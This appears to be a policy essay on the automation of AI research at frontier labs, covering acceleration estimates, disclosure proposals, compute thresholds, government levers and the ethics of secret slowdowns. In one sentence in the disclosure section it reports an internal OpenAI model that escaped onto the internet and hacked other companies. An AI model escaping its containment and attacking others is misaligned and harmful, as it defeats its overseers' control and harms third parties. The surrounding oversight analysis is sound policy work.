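In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That statement was defensible, but it left out most of the uncertainty in the fuller, unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one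 indicator in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February report, judging in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose framing and questions made the answers hard to interpret.

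By early November, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, and based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that the company was already past the threshold. No government body had to confirm any of these judgements, and the public learned of the gap between the two August versions only because Anthropic had let METR read both.

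### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers have published different kinds of figures, which makes comparison difficult. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that staff hand to AI agents. In October, the agents finished unaided an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

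A success rate does not measure how much faster research goes. If such tasks made up all of a researcher's work, agents did their share instantly, and the researcher did the rest at the old pace, the rise from 23 to 46 percent would take the researcher from about 1.3 to about 1.85 times normal speed. The real gain could be smaller, because someone has to check the agents' work, or larger, because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish.

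In October, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and although AI wrote most of its production code, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant something looser than the October report did, or AI's contribution may have grown in between, but outsiders can't tell which because the index is internal.

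| Company | What it has made public | What outsiders still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR's estimate of about twice the earlier pace, and its own statement that it met its threshold | Why METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration |
| OpenAI | Success rates by length and type of task | How much faster the research as a whole is going |
| Google DeepMind | No significant acceleration in October, then a "major factor" in November | Which description is right, and what changed |

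### What an outsider can work out

Public benchmarks give only limited warning about AI-run research. In April 2026, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, fitted curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But in August, Fist, Khan and colleagues noted in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) that Epoch's own index showed no recent speed-up.

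Anthropic's unreleased models provide evidence of acceleration that its public models alone do not, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but the internal models contradict this. Adding the newest of them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

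Cotra shows how much more an outsider can work out with arithmetic. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms had each contributed half of the old rate of progress. If the total rate doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms must contribute 1.5 times the old total rate, up from half of it, so they are improving three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the old rate, they are improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

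Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling progress through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range therefore implies that AI has multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by four to nine, or perhaps by ten because the easiest ideas get used up. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

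That agreement offers limited reassurance. Staff are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, which was one of METR's criticisms of the February survey, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experimental compute, tripling progress would take only about five times the labour. Anthropic could narrow the range by disclosing how progress responds to extra compute, but it withholds that kind of information from competitors.

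### The Institute for Progress proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues responded in August by proposing 23 measures, selecting ones that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be low.

They want companies to publish five kinds of information:

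- measurements of general AI capabilities and of what drives them
- scores on the skills that AI research needs, such as coding and designing experiments
- figures on each company's own automation, including the gap between its internal and public models and how it divides its compute
- how the company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that set out how its models should behave

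Federal and state law require almost none of the first three kinds. California and New York make developers publish safety frameworks that also cover internal models, but Fist and colleagues note that neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose that an internal model had escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. Even so, Fist and colleagues would leave the first three kinds voluntary. They ask Congress to mandate disclosure only of risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents, and to protect whistleblowers.

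Some of the bills that Fist and colleagues endorse would create new closed channels. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues accept that some sensitive information should go only to the government, though they generally prefer publication.

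They would also change who in government receives it. They want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the budget the Associated Press reported, and to place its staff inside the companies. Commerce would lead on frontier AI, while the NSA would focus on cyber security. The government has since moved the other way by putting the intelligence director in charge of its task force.

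Another group of measures concerns verification, or checking what a company or country does with its chips without relying on its word. CAISI and industry would run a consortium to build prototypes, set up hardware to test them and construct one fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would separately develop ways to monitor computing sites without the owner's cooperation. Satellites and power records can reveal the size of a data centre, but they can't easily show whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments, which is the distinction that matters most for AI-run research.

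### Would disclosure help rivals?

Anthropic made its redactions for fear that publication would speed up other developers. Fist and colleagues think the risk is manageable. They argue that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical trends, so publishing them would change little, and that the public's interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the commercial cost. They make an exception for specific new breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies lack.

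Events since then partly support them. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Laboratories had treated their loss curves as among their most sensitive data. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's curve, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later. Neither company had become less worried about competitors, but each evidently decided that the information was worth sharing. This suggests that laboratories sometimes treat information as too sensitive to publish out of habit. But a curve shows only how good the models are. The methods behind it would be far more useful to a rival, and METR found some of the redacted evidence hard even to describe without giving it away.

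Showing the evidence to a few people in confidence avoids most of this problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf a week later but conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified withholding the report from the public but not from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, provided the committee can keep the report secure and find someone able to interpret it. Mowshowitz has urged Congress, which can issue subpoenas, to demand the same material.

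Anthropic has also begun to publish more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic gives its current figures and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its risk staff's. This would go well beyond anything the June order provides, but it is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

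### The government's levers over compute

Officials have several ways to influence who gets computing power, and most of them leave little public trace.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company accept a defence order and fill it before its commercial orders. The act covers services as well as goods, so the Pentagon could plausibly use it to claim time on a cloud company's chips. Other customers would notice only that they had to wait. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. None of the known 2026 interventions involved such an order.

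The same act lets the government demand information from businesses. Fist and colleagues record that the Biden administration used it in January 2024 to collect details privately from frontier developers, and that in September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular but never finished it. The act generally requires officials to keep such information confidential if the company asks. The government therefore already has a closed way to learn about AI-run research, and it needs no new law to use it as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

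The Commerce Department decides whether to license sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. While chips are scarce, each one sold abroad leaves one fewer for American buyers. A January 2026 rule let Commerce consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, and required exporters to certify that American customers would not go short. The public can read the rule, but the Export Control Reform Act generally exempts licence applications from FOIA.

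Procurement may be the government's easiest tool to use, because companies want the business. A contract can reserve computing capacity for an agency or give it priority when demand is high. Outsiders can learn little about such arrangements from published budgets. In its request for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon listed autonomous systems separately for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. That figure doesn't show how many chips AI companies will set aside for the armed forces. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders cannot see what it spends on compute.

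Officials can also influence who gets access to finished models through the choice of trusted partners. For most firms, this access matters as much as chips do, because they rent AI from a developer and don't train their own.

| Lever | Documented use | What officials could also do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Private collection of information from developers in 2024 | Put a defence order for compute ahead of commercial customers |
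| Chip export licences | Case-by-case decisions on some sales to China | Steer scarce chips towards favoured buyers |
| Procurement | Pentagon agreements with eight AI companies | Reserve capacity, or reward companies that cooperate on releases |
| Trusted partners | A list of approved users for Mythos 5 | Give one firm a strong model well before its competitors |

The public record thus shows a lot of government influence over access but very little direct allocation of compute. The closest case came in April, when the White House objected to wider use of Mythos Preview, partly because officials feared there was not enough compute for everyone. As far as anyone has reported, they did not tell Anthropic how to divide its chips.

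Governments can allocate compute openly. Since January 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time and access to models. Researchers apply under published rules, and the foundation lists the projects it supports, so anyone can see who received resources. The amounts are tiny compared with what a frontier company uses.

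### Who was on the list

Press reports put the unpublished list of users that Commerce approved on 26 June at about 100 organisations. Mayer Brown read the list as covering only Mythos 5, but the America First Policy Institute describes it as covering Fable 5 as well.

The restriction lasted only four days before Commerce dropped the remaining controls, so being excluded did most firms little harm. A longer restriction would do more. A small security company that had to wait three months for a model its larger competitors were using might lose customers permanently. Independent researchers are in an even worse position, because the order presents early access as a way to protect infrastructure, and most of them do not run any.

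Allied governments depend on both American companies and American officials. The June controls reportedly covered every foreign national, which would include the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies can also refuse to submit their models. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

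On 3 December a British minister answered a question in Parliament about whether ministers had talked to Washington about letting the US government halt AI development. He replied only that the two countries discuss AI regularly. He also said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), but did not say which models it had missed. Fist and colleagues would give allies a firmer role by having national AI institutes write guidelines for automated research and develop verification tools together.

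### Why 10^26 no longer marks the frontier

Lawmakers have often used training compute to decide which models deserve attention, because a company can calculate it before the model exists. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the best-known cut-off of 10^26. Biden's 2023 order used that cut-off to decide which models developers had to report, and California's law uses it to define a frontier model.

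The measure works only if more capable models reliably need more compute, and Kaplan's account shows that they do not. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心, his colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure.

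Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A fixed compute cut-off would let through ever stronger models, and officials who lowered it to keep up would catch more and more harmless ones.

The threshold still has some use. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" means the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. California's law also places some requirements on the company as well as on each model. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold must keep publishing its safety framework, though it would not have to produce the state's release report for a new model below it.

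For AI-run research, a more basic flaw in the cut-off is that it applies to each model separately. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each, using 10^26 in total, without any of them coming close to the cut-off. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total research compute may be a more useful measure.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to measure how much of a company's compute goes to research that makes models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, hours used, model, user and purpose. It would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish each category's share. In their example, capability research would use 66 percent of the compute at a company that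 was not limiting it and 20 percent at one that was.

A company could cheat by mislabelling jobs, and Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand a determined attempt. They estimate that stronger auditing would reduce the error to about 6 percent. The auditors would need to see confidential records, but the published result would be a few percentages, which would be of little use to a rival.

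Logs help only at companies that someone monitors. backslashN worries that if a frontier model now takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train, computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train a dangerous one.

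## Can a slowdown be ordered or agreed in secret?

Officials or companies can try to slow AI research without telling the public. The clearest case from 2026 concerns encryption, which keeps bank payments, private messages and state secrets unreadable to outsiders.

### The encryption disclosures

Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in widely used internet encryption in 2026 while testing what unreleased models could do. The companies promptly told the US government and then consulted it on "what to disclose and when", according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. VandeHei says the private conversations began in the summer, so the secret lasted for months.

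The public learned about it in pieces over six days. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a discovery separate from the secret one. It said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers noted the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

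On Wednesday the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. It referred to "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use (quoted in PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026), but did not name the companies or the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, another of the eight, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He could not yet give all the details (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026).

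The Financial Times reported on Thursday that the two companies' models were behind the warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). On Saturday the companies confirmed the report and added that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards.

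### The reported request to pause

VandeHei reported the next day that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. On 8 December Barrett reported the NSA's denial.

Both accounts could be literally true. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration as a whole, and the companies had also told CAISI about their progress, so someone outside the NSA may have made the request. But his headline credits the NSA with the effort to slow AI, so the agency was disputing his main claim.

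The companies do not mention a pause in their joint statement. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This sounds more like an argument against a pause than a description of one, although the companies may have paused reluctantly. They have, however, restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

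### What the months of secrecy bought and cost

Secrecy gave officials time to study the discoveries and prepare instructions. As far as outsiders know, it also kept the methods from people who might misuse them. VandeHei considers the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking".

But secrecy helps defenders less with encryption than with an ordinary software flaw. A software maker can often prepare a fix before announcing the flaw. With encryption, thousands of organisations have to find and replace every use of the old methods. That can take years, and they would not know to speed up if the danger were kept secret.

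Delay matters even if nobody can break the old encryption yet, because adversaries, according to the NSA, are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, its records must stay private for ten years, and someone learns to break the old encryption twelve years from now. Records sent in the third and fourth years would still be sensitive when the encryption is broken, and starting the replacement six months late would expose another six months of records. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows a rule of thumb that the cryptographer Michele Mosca devised for quantum computers.

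Some buyers may have suffered more lasting harm. Sabin notes that certain equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life. An organisation that bought such equipment in October could not have considered a warning that came in December.

The delay probably mattered less to organisations that were already replacing their encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. A delay of a few months is a small part of such a schedule. But the transition already under way also weakens the case for waiting. The new standards had been public since 2024, so officials could have told everyone to adopt them faster without revealing where the weaknesses were.

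Sudden urgency could itself have given a rival a clue. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a warning that contains no technical instructions but reaches a competitor as well as the people it is meant to protect. A foreign intelligence service that heard such a warning in July might have put more people to work on the problem. A warning in December could have the same effect, so waiting postponed this risk without removing it.

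The announcements were also confusing. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said jointly that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", but also described a significant one. They told people to adopt new standards two days after Anthropic had expressed slightly less long-term confidence in two of them. Otto's report reasonably linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's announcement, given the public evidence, but the companies later said the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning were unrelated.

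According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026), markets reacted badly to a week of conflicting warnings, and the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm fears. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. Officials could have prevented much of the confusion by saying on Wednesday that the new standards were unaffected. The companies published that fact three days later, so it was evidently safe to reveal.

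### Why each company needs to know about the others

The encryption research was a narrow subject that few companies worked on, whereas a general slowdown would affect every leading developer's main business. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to make such an agreement enforceable.

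In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. In their model, two firms develop a technology, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both firms stop, that risk disappears, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

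In the paper's illustrative example, a firm's profit grows 50 percent a year while it develops and shrinks 25 percent a year while its rival develops. Each firm starts with a profit of 1 a year and discounts future money at 10 percent a year. If both stop today, each earns 1 a year forever, which is worth 1/0.10, or 10.

If both firms race, the two effects on profit combine into growth of 25 percent, but the disaster can happen at any time. With a yearly hazard of λ, racing is then worth 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.25) to each firm. If only one firm races, it gets 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.50), and the firm that stopped gets 1/(0.10 + λ + 0.25).

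The paper uses a hazard of 1, meaning that disaster would come after an average of one year of racing. The table adds two lower hazards. It assumes that each firm chooses once and never learns what the other chose, as would happen if both kept their decisions completely secret.

| Yearly hazard | Both stop | Race while the rival stops | Both race | Stop while the rival races | Chance of the rival stopping that makes it worth stopping |
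|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | None is high enough |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 5% |

At a hazard of 0.45, a firm does better by racing no matter what its rival does, even though both would gain if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin makes the same comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. A secret promise to stop would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

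At the two higher hazards, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops, so no one has to punish cheats. But each firm must think the other is likely enough to stop. The more dangerous the technology, the less confident each firm needs to be. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, but real companies do not. If one company thinks the hazard is 0.45 and the other thinks it is 1, they will disagree about whether a slowdown is in their interest. Keeping evidence of the danger secret makes that disagreement harder to settle.

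### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm learn, after a delay, that its rival has stopped. Two firms that are each sure the other is rational may still race forever if the delay is too long. With the paper's numbers, that can happen only if the average delay exceeds 15 years, so quite slow monitoring could be enough for such firms.

Doubt about whether a rival is rational does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever happens. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing its own plans alone. When firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, rational firms stop immediately in some equilibria and race forever in others. With high trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely. If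 the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level needed for high trust, the chance of such a race is at most a quarter.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make a slowdown harder. If each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, the two can still stop together when news takes more than roughly 28 months to arrive. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. These thresholds depend on invented rates, but the result suggests that a slowdown rivals can only partly observe might be worse than one they cannot observe at all.

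A permanent stop is unrealistic because companies can pause and resume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later model by the same economists, allows for this. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of it. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels pacing is the only equilibrium. The threat that a rival will start racing again can help deter a firm from racing.

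That threat works less well when companies hide their best AI models. In the later model, a firm whose progress stays hidden until deployment has more reason to cheat, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In practice, no developer can be certain how far ahead its rivals' internal models are.

Both models simplify the situation by assuming that there are only two firms and that each cares only about its own profits. The economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

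### Who would check a secret slowdown?

In both models, only the companies need to observe each other. A slowdown could therefore work without the public knowing if an agency inspected every company's records and told each one whether the others had complied. No public account of the encryption case mentions such an arrangement. If VandeHei is right that compliance was unclear, a company that paused may have had to guess what its competitors were doing.

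The NSA would be an awkward referee for encryption research, since a company might suspect the agency of wanting to continue the work alone.

Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to notice cheating. If only a few executives know that their company has promised to limit its training runs, an employee who sees an unusually large one has no reason to report it. Outside researchers cannot check the company's new models against a commitment they don't know about.

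In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes from *Racing to Ruin* that companies would need to share information about their progress and have tools to verify it, much as nuclear powers do in arms control. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has called for a verified slowdown, but the conclusion follows from the model in *Racing to Ruin*. The comparison also shows that verification and secrecy can coexist, since inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them.

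### Would a secret agreement be legal?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, but two companies that agree to delay better products risk breaking the law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled that year by agreeing not to do so.

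Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and struck down the ban. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to explain why their argument was different.

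Private, informal approval from an official may not protect companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices pointed out that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Companies that obey a binding government order are safer, because they have not agreed among themselves.

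The Defense Production Act allows some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Companies that follow its procedure gain a defence against competition lawsuits. The Attorney General must find that a less restrictive arrangement would not work, and publish that finding. Officials can close some meetings to protect classified information, but they could not easily hide the agreement's existence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies during the pandemic.

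These limits matter for private talks such as those at the White House in late September, where the heads of the AI companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump. That accord falls well short of a slowdown that each company can check. If the companies also privately agreed on limits, the president's approval alone would not protect them from lawsuits. Critics would also have reason to suspect a cartel. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the worry that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

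### Investors and voters

A general slowdown would affect many people who had no part in the agreement. Patients might wait longer for new medicines, while some workers might keep their jobs longer. Voters could reasonably support or oppose this trade-off, but only if they knew it had been made.

Investors have a more specific claim to know about a slowdown. In September, when Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI called for slower development, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Martin reports that AI stocks fell that week. American securities law forbids companies from misleading share buyers about facts that matter to the price, and an agreement to slow a company's main product would surely be such a fact. A company about to go public could hardly keep that agreement secret for long without risking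 a lawsuit.

Martin also cites a forecast that AI investment will reach as much as 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027. With investment that large, a slowdown would be an economic policy as well as a safety measure, and officials would normally have to defend it in Congress.

Public debate might produce the wrong answer. A company could exaggerate the danger to hold back competitors, and voters might reject a slowdown that experts considered essential. Secrecy would let officials avoid this debate at first, but if the agreement became public, they would face it then and also be accused of deceiving people.

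### What China would see

By mid-September, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Diplomats need some privacy to make offers they might later withdraw. American and Chinese officials met privately in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and six months later President Biden and Xi publicly affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

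If American companies slowed down secretly, Chinese developers would see no reason to slow down too. If they learned about it from a leak, they might suspect a trick or use the time to catch up. Beijing would also want to know whether American agencies were continuing the work in classified laboratories. A statement alone would not settle this, because it would be hard for outsiders to tell a halt in research from a halt in publication.

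Researchers can also reveal a secret by ceasing to publish. During the Second World War, American physicists withheld their papers on splitting the atom. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. AI companies could give a similar hint if they suddenly stopped publishing work on encryption.

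### A narrow pause and a general slowdown

A pause on one line of research is easier to agree on. Only a few groups may be doing that research, those groups can keep selling their products, and officials can explain the danger to a handful of people. Secrecy can also have a clear purpose if describing the research would help an attacker.

Even a small group can fail to agree. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results that might lead to an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and others soon followed. By contrast, in 1974 leading biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers generally complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. The biologists had to describe the danger openly,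 but everyone knew which experiments to stop. The bird flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 also did so publicly.

The boundary is harder to draw for AI and encryption. The same ability that helps a model prove an ordinary theorem may help it attack encryption. Sabin mentions speculation that AI might soon settle P versus NP, a problem in computer science whose solution could undermine modern cryptography. Pausing all work that might weaken encryption would therefore stop some highly valued mathematics, while a narrower pause might miss the next dangerous discovery.

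A narrow pause is also hard to verify. A few researchers could continue the work with a small share of a company's chips, and a log of computing jobs might show only that someone was running a mathematics model. The reported encryption pause had this weakness. The companies had also made their discoveries separately, so a pause at one company could not prevent another from succeeding.

A general slowdown is harder to arrange and easier to detect. Far more companies, including some outside the United States, would have to give up revenue and change how they use large amounts of compute. Suppliers would notice smaller chip orders, customers would ask why new models were late, and engineers would know that their experiments had been cancelled. Even if every company wanted to keep the slowdown secret, it would probably become public within months.

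## When is secrecy justified?

The officials who knew about the encryption weaknesses in 2026 had two things to keep secret: the methods, and the advice to replace old encryption sooner. Few people would have wanted the methods published. It is harder to say whether the officials should have delayed the advice, and philosophers have disagreed about such cases since the eighteenth century.

### The presumption against secrecy

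The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *The Principles of International Law*, written in the late 1780s, attacked the rule that let British ministers hide their dealings with foreign powers from Parliament. He objected mainly that secrecy prevented control, writing, "Over measures of which you have no knowledge, you can apply no controul." Parliament could refuse to pay for a war or punish the minister who started it, but he thought both remedies came too late, because people could stop a plan only if they knew of it beforehand. Once a war had begun, ending it also depended on the enemy, and a minister with a majority in Parliament had little reason to fear punishment.

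Bentham also thought secrecy made officials worse at their jobs. A minister whom nobody could scrutinise could appoint obedient nonentities, and ignorance could pass for wisdom. He challenged his opponents to find a case, real or imagined, in which openness in foreign affairs did substantial harm. In a footnote, he put the burden on them to show a "specific mischief".

Bentham did not want openness everywhere. He generally favoured secret ballots because open voting could expose voters to pressure from powerful people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). Writing about legislatures in *On Publicity*, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" that should not be the normal system of government. But he would suspend publicity where it would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people or punish guilty people too severely. His later constitutional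 plan restricted speech where national security was at stake, according to Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*. Even then, he wanted careful, independent scrutiny to make sure that officials were not using security laws to silence critics.

The exception for information that helps an enemy could justify keeping almost everything about AI secret, since almost any fact might help a rival a little. This seemed less of a problem to Bentham, partly because he thought Britain was stronger than any two other nations and had no need of surprise. He was also writing about treaties and negotiations, and reading a treaty does not give anyone a weapon, whereas reading a method for breaking widely used encryption might.

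In *Secrets* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok rejected any general presumption for or against secrecy, because people need some control over what others know about them. She argued that governments are different because they combine secrecy with power over people, who cannot defend themselves against what is hidden from them. She therefore placed the burden of justification on officials who keep secrets rather than on citizens who ask about them.

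Requiring officials to prove that secrecy is needed settles doubtful cases in favour of openness, which could be disastrous when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose publishing a technical method would bring 5 units of benefit but had a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, twice the benefit, but officials could never prove that the harm would happen, because it probably would not. Wrongly keeping a method secret is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, since a published recipe for a virus cannot be recalled. Bok's principle can meet this objection if officials only have to show how the harm could plausibly occur and how bad it would be.

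### Plans that work only in secret

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it could not be made public. He reasoned that if announcing a plan would make everyone oppose it, they must oppose it because it threatens them with injustice. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced the principle it was acting on, other small states would unite against it, or rival powers would compete to take the small state. The plan depends on surprise, and Kant took that as a sign that it was wrong.

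Kant's test is hypothetical, so it does not require anyone to publish anything. A plan that passes may still be unjust because, as Kant admitted, a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. A government strong enough to threaten companies openly could therefore pass the test with a policy that a weaker government would have to conceal.

The test also seems to condemn some obviously innocent secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date. The plan looks better when stated more generally, because the police can say publicly that "we will sometimes raid criminals without warning." But Kant did not explain how general a maxim should be, so an official can make almost any secret pass the test by describing it vaguely enough.

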